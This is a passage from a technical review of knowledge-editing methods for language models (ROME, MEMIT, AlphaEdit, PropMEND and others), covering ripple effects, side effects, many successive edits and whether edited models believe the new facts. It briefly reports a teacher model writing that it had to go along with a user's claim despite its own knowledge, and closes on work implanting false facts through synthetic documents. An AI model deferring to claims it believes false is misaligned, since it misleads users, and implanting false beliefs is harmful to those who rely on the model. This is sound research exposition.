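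The errors fit the idea rather well. One edit made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria. When asked which country he is *not* a citizen of, the edited models still tended to answer "Syria", and the gradients for the plain and negated sentences were very similar. When asked what language he speaks, they often answered "Syria" instead of "Arabic", and the gradient for "Syria" was closer to that of the edited fact than the gradient for "Arabic" was. When Qin and colleagues edited a bilingual model in one language and questioned it in the other, the model performed poorly and the gradient similarity was near zero. Edits seem to change whatever shares their weights, whether or not the change follows logically from the edited fact.

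### A second step that misses the edit

Separate storage can't explain every failure. A model may never have stored which country the world's tallest building is in, and may work it out from two other facts each time. It would first identify the building as the Burj Khalifa, then recall that the Burj Khalifa is in the United Arab Emirates. Earlier research suggests that models take the first step in their early layers and the second in later ones.

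He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, studied how this affects ROME. Suppose an edit at layer 5 moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain. If a prompt contains the words "Burj Khalifa", layer 5 receives the edited key and returns the new value. The question about the tallest building doesn't contain those words, so the network only identifies the Burj Khalifa partway through its layers. If that happens after layer 5, the edited layer has already run, and a later layer supplies the old country. Researchers call this "hopping too late", and *CaKE* (2025) describes the same mechanism. It adds that methods that edit late layers have the opposite problem, because the network may already have completed the first step with the old fact.

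He and colleagues tested this by editing GPT-J at different layers and asking two-step questions from MQuAKE. The last column shows how often the model kept its answers about neighbouring subjects in CounterFact. All figures are percentages:

| Edited layers | Edit needed in the first step | Edit needed in the second step | Average | Neighbouring answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 16.1 | 76.3 |
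| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 65.6 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 31.6 | 17.0 |

Early edits worked better for the first step and late edits for the second, as the explanation predicts. Late edits have another disadvantage, because the key for a subject depends more on the surrounding words in later layers. The similarity between the keys for an original prompt and a reworded one fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25.

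Writing the same fact into six layers nearly doubled the average, but it also ruined most of the neighbouring answers and made the model's text very repetitive. The remedy therefore loses much of what made ROME attractive. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes a similar trade-off among facts about a single subject. If a footballer changes clubs, facts that depend on the club should change, but his nationality should not. When such facts lie close together in the network, even a modest edit can damage those that should stay the same.

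Strong edits can also keep a model from drawing their consequences. After an edit that makes the Eiffel Tower the world's tallest building, a model asked which country the world's tallest building is in may answer "Eiffel Tower" instead of "France". He and colleagues measured this by blocking the intermediate name and counting how many more answers were right. Of the answers that were right with the name blocked, 3.2% had been displaced by it in the unedited model, 29.8% after an edit at layer 5, and 55.8% after edits to six layers. The old answer also remained among the model's ten most likely tokens in 46% of cases, which agrees with the experiment in which a single mask restored many old answers.

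*ACE* (2025) examined chained questions in GPT-J and found that attention layers, which ROME and MEMIT do not edit, can also store facts, so the edited layer may not be the only one that matters.

### How well unedited models chain facts

Models can fail to combine facts they know even when nothing has been edited, so editing doesn't explain some of the failures. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested current, unedited models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with their written reasoning switched off. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names and among 16 decoy chains, the models could link up to three of them with at least 94% accuracy. When they had to recall the facts from memory, their accuracy was 37–64% with two facts and at most 12% with four, although they knew every fact separately. Accuracy dropped in a similar way when 12 other models, with between 0.8 billion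 and 2.8 trillion weights, did a related task with artificial networks of names.

This affects how to read editing scores, because even a perfect method, one that made the new fact exactly like the facts a model learned in training, might still fail a large share of chained questions that the model has to answer without reasoning. Test sets partly allow for this if they leave out questions the unedited model gets wrong. For the same reason, size alone is unlikely to fix the problem.

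The form in which a network learns a fact may matter too. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) studies the "two-hop curse", the finding that models fine-tuned on two linked facts often can't combine them. It argues that this happens because fine-tuning stores a fact as an answer to output, while the second step of a chain needs it as an entity to look up. A model that has learned to output "Burj Khalifa" may not have learned to use the Burj Khalifa as the subject of another question. When the researchers wrote new facts in the form that the second step uses, the model combined them more often than facts it had already learned. If this holds for correcting facts as well as adding them, ripple failure would be partly caused by how editing methods write facts, which better methods could fix.

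### Training an editor to spread its changes

PropMEND, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, keeps the basic idea of MEND but trains it on consequences. It uses a second network, called a hypernetwork, which learns to turn the gradient for one sentence into a better change of weights. Training repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient that would teach the model a new sentence, such as one about who has become prime minister.
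2. Let the hypernetwork modify this gradient, and apply the result to the model's weights.
3. Ask the edited model questions that depend on the new fact, such as what year the prime minister was born.
4. Adjust the hypernetwork to make the right answers more probable.

After training, the hypernetwork needs only the sentence as input. It has to produce an edit that also changes the consequences of the fact, without a list of what they are.

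On RippleEdits questions whose answers do not appear in the edit, a Llama model with one billion weights got 9.2% right before editing, 12.7% with MEMIT and 22.4% with PropMEND. Placing the fact in the prompt also gave 22.4%. Since the small model lacked much of the background knowledge that RippleEdits requires, Liu and colleagues built a second test from famous people, countries and companies. A typical item says that an invented man, Adam Jacobson, was born in the United States, and then asks for the currency of the country where he was born. They used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and varied whether the real entities and the relations had appeared in the hypernetwork's training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

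| Method | Both familiar | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| MEMIT | 16.0 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| PropMEND | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| PropMEND, larger hypernetwork and more data | 98.5 | 42.2 | 42.9 | 17.8 |
| Fact in the prompt | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |

On familiar material, PropMEND matches or beats the prompt, so editing the weights can change a fact's consequences along with the fact. This result depends on training on those consequences. In a version that edited fewer layers, training on rewordings of the fact instead of dependent questions cut the score from 56.7% to 10.6%.

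A hypernetwork about 20 times as large, trained on more than seven times as many examples, raised the score on wholly new material (last column) only from 17.7% to 17.8%. It seems to have learned particular connections between facts, and hardly any general skill at working out what follows from an edit. The smaller hypernetwork does only modestly better on new material than no edit, and the larger one has more weights than the model it edits. Liu and colleagues tested only single edits with short answers, and found in a preliminary study that longer answers tended to get worse.

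### Training on background stories

Gao and colleagues consider a bare fact triple a poor way to teach a model. In their method, another model writes a short background story that explains the change, as a news article would. The model to be edited then generates related facts it already stores and combines them with the new fact to form questions. If the edit gives McDonald's a new chief executive, for example, one question is "What is the slogan of the company that this person leads?"

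Two copies of the model answer these questions. One, the teacher, is given the story, and the other, the student, usually isn't. Training adjusts the student until its answers match the teacher's, so the student has to learn the new fact in a form it can use for reasoning.

With Qwen3-32B, this procedure raised accuracy on MQuAKE's chained questions to 89.0% when the model answered immediately. The same procedure reached only 36.0% when the training questions asked just for the edited fact, which is strong evidence that practice with consequences accounts for most of the improvement. Giving the teacher a story instead of an isolated fact also helped. When given an isolated fact, the teacher sometimes wrote that it had to go along with the user's claim despite its own knowledge, and the student learned to treat the fact as a temporary assumption.

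The method worked less well when the edited model wrote out its reasoning. If training had covered only final answers, accuracy on MQuAKE fell from 89.0% to 43.6%. In one case, the model's output stated the edited fact that Harry Kendall Thaw had married Vishal Bhardwaj, described it as fictional and reverted to the original fact. Training on the teacher's written reasoning as well raised accuracy to 83.0%. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, trained only on final answers, fell less, from 84.8% to 78.3%.

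Invented marriages are implausible, and a model that doesn't accept them isn't obviously malfunctioning. A test with plausible changes of officials and executives is more relevant to people who want to correct real errors. Gao and colleagues built one in which the new office-holders are fictional, so the model can't have encountered them in training. Their method reached 94.4% on the test's chained questions with reasoning, after training on final answers alone. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 83.5%, so much of the gain on this kind of update doesn't require the new method. On questions that combined two or three new facts, the new method reached 99.0% and fine-tuning 37.5%. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all scored below 4% on the ordinary chained questions.

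These are the best results so far for a correction that changes a network's own weights. The method requires generating and answering a set of questions for every new fact, though half the usual number worked nearly as well. Gao and colleagues also found that their models sometimes applied a new fact where it didn't belong. The network still has to learn the consequences from training examples, whereas a diagnosis engine computes them without such examples.

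### Computing the consequences outside the network

Shi and colleagues' EchoEdit moves much of this computation out of the weights. It keeps a graph of fact triples around each edited fact, taking triples from an external database and adding related ones from the language model. The model then writes a rule for what else should change. In one example, the graph wrongly gives Kenya as Barack Obama's birthplace, and the edit changes this to Hawaii. The resulting rule also changes his nationality and citizenship to American and removes triples irrelevant to the question, such as the one naming his wife.

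A separate planner breaks a chained question into simple ones. For each simple question, the system looks up an answer in the graph and also gets one from the language model, whose prompt includes the edited fact. If the two answers differ, a third component picks the one that fits the edit better.

With the eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1, EchoEdit correctly answered 68.6% of MQuAKE's chained questions about invented changes and 89.4% of those about real ones. Its scores on RippleEdits were about 53%. With a seven-billion-weight Qwen model, its MQuAKE scores were lower, at 52.1% and 74.8%. Another method that relies on written reasoning narrowly beat it there on the real changes. Shi and colleagues then removed one part of EchoEdit at a time. Llama's score on the invented changes fell from 68.6% to 56.5% without the planner, 51.3% without the rules and 32.8% without the graph.

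EchoEdit is therefore consistent largely because it uses an explicit list of facts and written rules about how they depend on each other, which is close to how Livingstone works. The rules are less reliable than Livingstone's constraints, because a language model writes new ones for each edit and no engineer has checked them. A rule that citizenship follows from birthplace, for example, holds in the United States but not in many other countries. The correction is also stored in the graph, so the language model by itself would still give the old answers.

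## What an edit disturbs that should have stayed the same

An edit can also fail in the opposite way, by changing answers that had no reason to change.

### Telling damage from consequences

A side effect is a change in a belief or ability that the correction gave no reason to change. To identify side effects, we need to know which changes the correction did call for. Cohen and colleagues use R(δ) for the set of facts that a model has to add, change or delete after an edit δ to match the world as the edit describes it. A change to any fact outside R(δ) is a side effect. If an edit moves Lionel Messi to a new club, R(δ) may include the league he plays in and the country he lives in.

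Separating an edit's consequences from its damage takes a judgment about which facts depend on which, because the size of a change doesn't distinguish the two. Researchers use the term "ripple effects" for both. Cohen and colleagues use it for changes that ought to happen, while Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, use it for damage that an editor should eliminate. Their measure averages the change over all the old facts, so it would count the loss of Messi's old league as damage.

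In a diagnosis engine, the system model determines which changes are consequences of an edit and which are side effects. When the engineer declared the adder A1 healthy, M1 became much more likely to be faulty. That is a consequence, because constraints connect both components to the same reading. The probability of a fault in a separate circuit would not have changed. The engine computes its changes from the same constraints that define which changes are right, so it has no side effects by its own model's standard. It can still be wrong about the machine, as it was about the damaged wire.

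A language model has no such constraints, so researchers test it on a sample of facts they judge unrelated to the edit and call the score specificity or locality. In CounterFact, these are facts about neighbouring subjects, such as other Seattle landmarks when the edit moves the Space Needle to Paris.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) argues that such tests are too narrow to capture all the side effects. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) describes a proposal to compare all of a model's output probabilities before and after the edit, which would reveal when a model gives the same answer with much less confidence. It also cites a finding that edited models drift towards the edit's new object when an unrelated prompt contains text related to the edit.

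### Which facts move with the edited one

A ROME edit disturbs other keys in proportion to their overlap with the edited key. Since the key comes from the subject's name, the edit should disturb other facts about the same subject most.

In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) tested this on small models whose knowledge they controlled completely. They generated random networks of facts with 200 entities and 50 relations, and trained GPT-2-style models on them until the models knew about 99% of the facts. In the "even" network, any two entities were equally likely to be linked. In the "uneven" one, a few entities had many links and most had few, as in real data. Because the facts were random, none followed from another, so any unedited fact that changed was a side effect.

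The table gives the percentage of cases in which the edited model's top answer was right:

| Network, layers in the model | Edited fact | Edited fact, reworded | Other facts about the subject | Other subjects, same relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, 6 | 98.2 | 95.1 | 57.2 | 100.0 |
| Even, 12 | 99.1 | 45.2 | 39.6 | 99.8 |
| Even, 24 | 99.7 | 17.3 | 35.9 | 99.1 |
| Uneven, 6 | 100.0 | 76.6 | 47.6 | 99.9 |
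| Uneven, 12 | 98.8 | 72.3 | 24.8 | 99.9 |
| Uneven, 24 | 95.1 | 75.9 | 16.5 | 99.8 |

Nearly all the damage was to facts about the edited subject. CounterFact's neighbours are the kind of facts in the last column, so its specificity score mostly tests facts that ROME is least likely to disturb.

The facts about the edited subject that changed tended to have a relation similar to the edited one. Their output vectors also tended to move a long way for a given shift in the subject's vector. Takahashi and colleagues also report that facts with many similar objects nearby were more likely to change, but the difference was small and went the other way in one of the six models.

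In the uneven network, the number of facts about the subject was the best predictor of how much harm an edit did, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.94. In the even network, the correlations were only 0.26 to 0.33. The relationship may partly reflect the fact that when a subject has more facts, there are more for an edit to damage.

Overlap doesn't fully explain which facts survive an edit. In the 24-layer model of the uneven network, the edit shifted the layer's output by similar amounts on average for facts about the same subject (5.9) and facts with the same relation (4.7). Yet only 16.5% of the same-subject facts survived, compared with 99.8% of the same-relation facts. These models read three-token sentences, with one token for each name, so the exact percentages may not carry over to ordinary text.

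### Damage from a single edit

Wang and colleagues looked for damage across a much wider set of facts by editing GPT-2 XL and measuring its perplexity on 30,319 facts from a public database. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a rise means the model now assigns the fact a lower probability.

Wang and colleagues measured each fact's distance from the edit in two ways, by counting links in the database and by comparing the model's own vectors for the facts. In one sample of single ROME edits, perplexity fell by 2.2 on average for facts directly linked to the edited one and rose by 4.7 for facts with no connection to it. When distance was measured with the model's vectors, perplexity rose by 1.1 for the closest facts and fell by 1.0 for unconnected ones. So closeness inside the network seems to predict damage better than closeness in meaning does. The pattern is noisy,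 though. MEMIT's results were less regular, and after 50 ROME edits perplexity had risen by 65 to 99 at every distance.

Wang and colleagues also report that a single edit markedly changes only a few facts, counting a change as marked if it is more than two standard deviations above the average. The changes roughly followed a normal distribution, and about 2% of any normal distribution lies above that point, so this finding is little evidence of how serious the damage is.

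To repair the damage, they retrain the model on the facts most similar to the edited one. Repairing five facts lowered overall perplexity, while repairing ten was slightly worse than repairing five. In one example, a damaged fact that ranked just outside the five most similar stayed wrong.

### Several facts about one subject

When a person moves to another country, a model may need several edits about that person, such as a new employer, address and citizenship. CounterFact hardly tests this, because it averages only 1.1 edits per subject. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) built a test set with an average of 4.9 edits per subject and tried six editing methods on three models.

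ROME, MEMIT and a related method, PMET, did much worse when edits shared a subject. The first edit scored much lower if the last one was about the same subject, so later edits were damaging earlier ones. The other three methods were hardly affected, but they were also less effective at editing overall.

The cause is again the key. Duan and colleagues found that the similarity between the keys for two facts about one subject approached 1, the maximum. ROME's second edit sets the output for that key to its own target, so the first edit is lost unless the new target happens to include it. If MEMIT receives both facts in one batch, it has two targets for nearly the same key, and its output should fall somewhere between them. Livingstone avoids this problem because each component's mode has its own variable.

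The usual measure, the neighbourhood score, did not detect this damage. In a trial with MEMIT on GPT-J, the score stayed the same as the number of edits per subject rose from one to three, even though edit success fell.

*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) proposes a method called RoSE for this case, but its performance still drops quickly over successive edits. On an eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, RoSE's overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40.

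### Many edits in a row

Successive edits can ruin a model. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) edited Llama 2 and other models one fact at a time and tested their general knowledge, arithmetic and common sense. Most methods did little harm with fewer than 20 edits, but scores then dropped sharply for models edited with ROME. Models edited with PMET held up for hundreds of edits. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters. Larger models deteriorated more slowly under ROME, but size made little difference under MEMIT.

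*Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the harm to weight changes that are too large and that add up. In GPT-2 XL, a single ROME edit changed a tenth of the weights in the edited table by more than 17%.

MEMIT can add 10,000 facts in one batch, balancing each new fact against all the others, so the number of facts is not in itself the problem. When edits arrive separately, each one protects the sample of old keys from Wikipedia but may overwrite earlier edits.

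*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large the edited table can grow in the worst case. If a method ignores earlier edits, the table can grow in proportion to the number of edits, t. If each edit also protects the earlier ones, the growth is at most proportional to log t. If the edits are made together in a batch, the growth stays below a fixed limit. The calculation assumes that the keys and the required changes stay within bounds, which fails when a model is close to collapse.

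### How AlphaEdit protects other keys

MEMIT treats damage to old facts as an error to keep small. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to rule it out by allowing changes only in directions that the old keys don't use. The program works as follows:

1. It runs 100,000 facts from Wikipedia through the network and collects their keys as the columns of a table K₀.
2. It finds the directions in which these keys have almost no extent, which are the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalues below 0.01. Together they make up the null space.
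3. It builds a projection P, a table that keeps the part of a vector that lies in the null space and removes the rest.
4. It multiplies every change Δ by P before adding it to the weights.

For any key in the sample, P leaves practically nothing, so (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ and the old outputs stay the same. The program then chooses Δ to minimize

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

where K₁ and V₁ are the keys and values of the new facts and Kₚ contains the keys of earlier edits. The first term fits the new facts, the second keeps the change small, and the third protects the earlier edits.

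The two-dimensional layer used earlier for ROME shows both the benefit and the cost. Suppose (0.6, 0.8) is the only key in the sample. The null space is then the direction at right angles to it, (0.8, −0.6), and the edit again tries to move the output for (1, 0) to (0, 1):

| Key | Output before | After, without projection | After, with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), edited | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.61, 0.39) |
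| (0.6, 0.8), protected | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.3, 1.1) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, 1), not in the sample | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.29, 0.71) |

The protected key no longer moves at all. But the edit gets only 39% of the way to its target instead of 50%, and a key outside the sample now moves. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) notes that in real networks, too, the projection weakens an edit whose key lies largely in the protected directions. The projection also can't do much to protect other facts about the edited subject, because they have nearly the same key and the layer's output has to change for them too.

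Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 with eight billion weights, in batches of 100. These are the percentages of cases in which the model ranked the intended object first of two:

| Method | Edited prompt | Reworded prompt | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

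Random ranking would give 50%, so the models edited with ROME and MEMIT had lost almost everything that the neighbourhood test measures. Models edited with AlphaEdit also kept their scores on six general language tasks through 3,000 edits, while scores with the older methods were approaching zero after 2,000.

Its neighbourhood score still fell by more than 21 points, although in theory the projection leaves preserved facts untouched. The theory covers only the keys in the sample, and eigenvalues below 0.01 are not exactly zero. *BetaEdit* (2026) found that the change leaking through to preserved facts grew with the number of edits and was often larger than MEMIT's.

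### How many edits are possible now

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the 2,000-edit experiment and got almost the same scores. After 5,000 edits, success was between 48% and 49% on all four models tested, no better than chance. After 10,000, it was back up to 97.8% on GPT-J and 69.4% on Llama 3, but it did not recover on the other two. It is hard to see why thousands of further edits would repair a broken model, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is an artefact of the evaluation.

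The decline in Llama 3's general ability is clearer. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 over the 10,000 edits, and it became worse at telling which requests to refuse. AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, possibly because their layers are built differently.

Liu and colleagues reached 10,000 edits, made one at a time, with much smaller losses. Their method updates the weights so that the result always equals what a single batch of all the edits so far would have given:

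W_new = W + λ₁(v − Wk)kᵀA⁻¹

Here k and v are the new fact's key and value, λ₁ is the weight given to new facts, and A is a running sum over all the keys, old and new. The match with a batch is exact only if the edited layers don't affect one another's keys and values. On Qwen3 with eight billion weights, the results for CounterFact were:

| Number of edits | Edited prompt | Reworded prompt | MMLU |
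|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 72.5 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 72.5 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 70.5 |

In this test, an edit succeeds only if the new object is the model's top answer, so the scores are not comparable with AlphaEdit's. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 edits lowered the success rate by 7.5 points and the MMLU score by two points. These drops don't include any damage from the first 1,000 edits. Only about half of the edits worked when the question was reworded, which is a more serious weakness.

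Other recent methods, such as UltraEdit and RLEdit, have handled 20,000 edits in 200 batches. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found that both depend on rescaling the vectors involved before computing a change, using a running average and spread from all the edits so far. Performance collapsed at once without this rescaling. When it was used, later edits worked better if the earlier ones had been made than if the program started halfway through the list, probably because the running statistics become more accurate. Ma and colleagues prove that the changes then interfere less and less with one another, assuming that the statistics drift more slowly over time. They could check this only indirectly.

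Some results are weaker. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that with existing lifelong methods, Llama 3 began to lose general knowledge and earlier edits after 5,000 of 20,000 edits. In *SCAN*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) change only a small set of components for each fact, and report that general ability held up through 3,000 edits. The limit has therefore risen from dozens of edits to somewhere between a few thousand and 20,000, at least for models with around eight billion weights.

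### Do fewer side effects mean fewer consequences?

An editor that protects old facts more strictly might also protect facts that ought to change. Liu and colleagues show that ROME and AlphaEdit are two extremes of one formula, which weighs errors on new facts against errors on old ones. The formula has no term for other facts that should change as a consequence of the edit. If an edit gives Prince a new sibling, the matching fact about the sibling belongs to a different key. The formula treats that fact as an old one, so a perfect projection would preserve the wrong answer. The model could still correctly answer questions that pass through the name "Prince".

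Experiments that measured both two-step questions and neighbouring answers had mixed results. He and colleagues found a clear trade-off on GPT-J, where writing a fact into six layers instead of one got more two-step questions right but ruined most of the neighbouring answers.

In other cases, propagation and the preservation of other facts have improved or worsened together. In Gao and colleagues' tests, models edited with AlphaEdit answered more chained questions correctly than those edited with MEMIT or ROME, so stricter protection did not reduce propagation. This is probably because more of AlphaEdit's edits took effect. In Takahashi and colleagues' even network, the deeper models were worse both at applying the edit to reworded questions and at keeping other facts about the subject, though rewording is a much easier test than propagation. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong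 Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, argue that existing methods fit the edited prompt too closely, which harms both the spread of the new fact and the model's general ability.

A clumsy edit can cause both kinds of failure, and a better method can reduce both. But protecting old facts more strictly isn't enough, because some of them should change. PropMEND and Gao and colleagues' method use training examples to learn which ones.

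## Whether an edited network believes the new fact

An operator who sets a valve to "healthy" changes what Livingstone believes about it. When an edited network answers "Paris" to a question about the Space Needle, it is less clear that any belief has changed. The doubt comes down to a short argument:

1. Correcting a belief means replacing one belief with another, so the network must have beliefs.
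2. A belief affects many answers and decisions, not just one.
3. So a right answer to the edited prompt does not show that anyone has corrected a belief.

The usual test can't distinguish a new belief from a habit of producing one word after one name, but this doesn't imply that the edit failed.

### Does a network have beliefs to correct?

People correct many things that have no beliefs. An editor who fixes a date in an encyclopedia has corrected it, even though its other articles stay the same. Hase and colleagues consider whether a language model is a database of this kind. If it is, the people who built it are responsible for any contradictions in its answers, and a ripple failure only means that somebody left a related entry unchanged. A developer could still correct such a model, but would have to find every fact that depends on the new one.

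They also discuss the view that a language model simulates the many people who wrote its training text. A model that continues a flat-earther's blog post should write that the Earth is flat, but this isn't evidence of what the model itself takes to be true. On this view, only the simulated writers have beliefs, and an edit doesn't specify whose belief it is meant to change. The edit might then work in one context and fail in another because the model simulates a different writer in each.

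Developers train chat models further on human ratings, which favour true and consistent answers. Hase and colleagues think this could give a model beliefs of its own, though nobody knows to what extent it does. They doubt that a model has learned any process for revising beliefs, but cite evidence that models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved reliable. A failed edit is therefore hard to interpret, because the editing method may be poor, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or the model may be imitating its training text rather than aiming for consistency.

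### Four criteria for a belief

A network trained only to predict the next word might keep track of what is true because this helps it predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue this in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, in reply to some sceptics who say such a network can't know anything. They say this view confuses the goal of training with the means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet people track the truth in some matters.

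Whether any network does so is a matter for experiment. Researchers often look for beliefs with a probe, a small separate program that reads a network's activations and tries to tell whether the network takes a sentence to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling such an internal state belief-like:

- **Accuracy.** On questions where the model ought to know the answer, the states should mostly match the truth. Otherwise they can't explain why the model performs well.
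- **Coherence.** The model should not represent a sentence and its negation as both true, and rewording a sentence should make no difference. The states should also cover combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the states should work for cities, numbers and any other subject.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the state when it produces text. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers flip its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false and it recommends a newspaper instead, it was using that representation.

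All four come in degrees, and none is enough alone. One set of probes recognized true sentences with over 80% accuracy, but with only 40–60% accuracy when the test included sentences with "not". The probes had found a feature that correlates with truth in simple sentences. The pattern that separates true from false statements about cities also seems to differ between plain and negated sentences, which is weak evidence against uniformity.

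Livingstone meets most of these criteria by design. Its constraints rule out contradictory entries, every component has the same kind of variable, and the executive acts on the values. Only accuracy depends on the evidence and on how well the engineers wrote the model.

Coherence and use both suggest that a belief affects more than one answer. But people aren't perfectly coherent either. Someone who knows that a street has a new name may still give a taxi driver the old one. So a single wrong answer after an edit is weak evidence that the model lacks the belief, much weaker than a broad pattern of wrong answers.

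A model can express 80% confidence in an album title either by giving the title a probability of 80% or by giving a probability of 100% to a sentence that names the title and adds "I am 80% sure of it". Hase and colleagues point out that an edit to the first kind of confidence may leave the second unchanged, and that nobody knows which reflects what the model believes. ROME and MEMIT change the probabilities of words, so an edited model could give the new answer and still express doubt about it in the next sentence.

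### Negated questions and true-or-false questions

Some of the clearest evidence of incoherence comes from *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, which tested nine methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on models with seven or eight billion weights. Each method made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. One edit was meant to make the model give English as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The model then had to complete either "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" or the same sentence with "is not". The experiment also tested the opposite edit, which was meant to teach the model that her mother tongue is *not* English.

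The table gives the percentage of cases in which Llama 3, edited with MEMIT, answered with the word from the edit ("English" in this example):

| Test set | Edit "is", question "is" | Edit "is", question "is not" | Edit "is not", question "is not" | Edit "is not", question "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
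| WikiCounterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

On three of the test sets, the figures are high where the edit and the question disagree. They would be low if the edits had changed beliefs. This suggests that the edit ties the name "Darrieux" to the word "English" almost regardless of the words in between.

The last column is the most damaging because the model usually answers "English" even after an edit stating that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English. It would have no reason to do so if it had learned this from the edit. The column for plain edits with negated questions is harder to interpret, because "is not English" was a true completion before the edit and the main results include no scores for unedited models, which may also handle negation badly. The failure is also less universal than the paper claims, since on WikiCounterfact the model answered only 6.2% of negated questions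 with the edited word.

A second test asks the model to judge whether a statement such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true. After MEMIT edits, Qwen 2.5 produced the new answer for 93.4% of CounterFact prompts but judged only 37.3% of the statements correctly. For AlphaEdit, the figures were 86.0% and 31.2%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the models seem to still reject many of the new facts they produced when prompted. Some of these scores may also reflect a general tendency to favor one answer. EMMET showed the opposite pattern on MQuAKE, with 38.2% of the prompts and 74.1% of the judgments correct.

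*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* attributes the problem to the aim of editing itself. An editing program looks for a small change that makes the network produce the wanted word, without specifying when the network should not produce it. The paper compares this to adversarial attacks, in which a tiny change to a picture makes a program mislabel it. The comparison is plausible for methods that learn from a single prompt. It applies less to training on dependent questions, which gives the network some examples of where a fact applies.

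### Answers that the model has to finish by itself

*The Mirage of Model Editing* tested whether editing can correct real mistakes. It collected 19,249 questions from three standard sets and edited each model on the ones it had answered wrongly. Six methods corrected 38.5% of the answers on average with single edits to a version of Llama 2, although they scored around 96% on the usual tests.

Most of the difference comes from help that the usual tests give the model. They feed it the correct answer one token at a time and check only whether it predicts the next token, so an early mistake can't lead to later ones. They also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, and they give credit for partial matches. The paper removed these aids one at a time on 3,000 questions with Llama 3. The table gives the success rate in percent, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.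 (WISE stores new facts in an added memory.)

| Test conditions | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 |
| Instructions come before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 |
| Model continues from its own words | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 |
| Another model judges the answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 |
| Answer runs until the model stops | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 |

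These success rates are a better guide to how useful the edits are than to whether the model believes them, because they don't separate faults in writing from evidence against a coherent belief. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. The answer is correct, and the repetition is a fault in the model's writing. Another answered a question about April Fools' Day with the right date but added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd, which does suggest that the model lacks a coherent belief.

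### Training on documents that take the fact for granted

A single sentence may not be enough to create a belief. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) described a whole world around each new fact, with background and consequences. This settles some questions that a bare triple leaves open, such as whether a different law of gravity would change the length of the year. The paper used 24 false facts of four kinds: events after the model's training text ended, altered versions of earlier events, subtle technical errors, and egregious falsehoods such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

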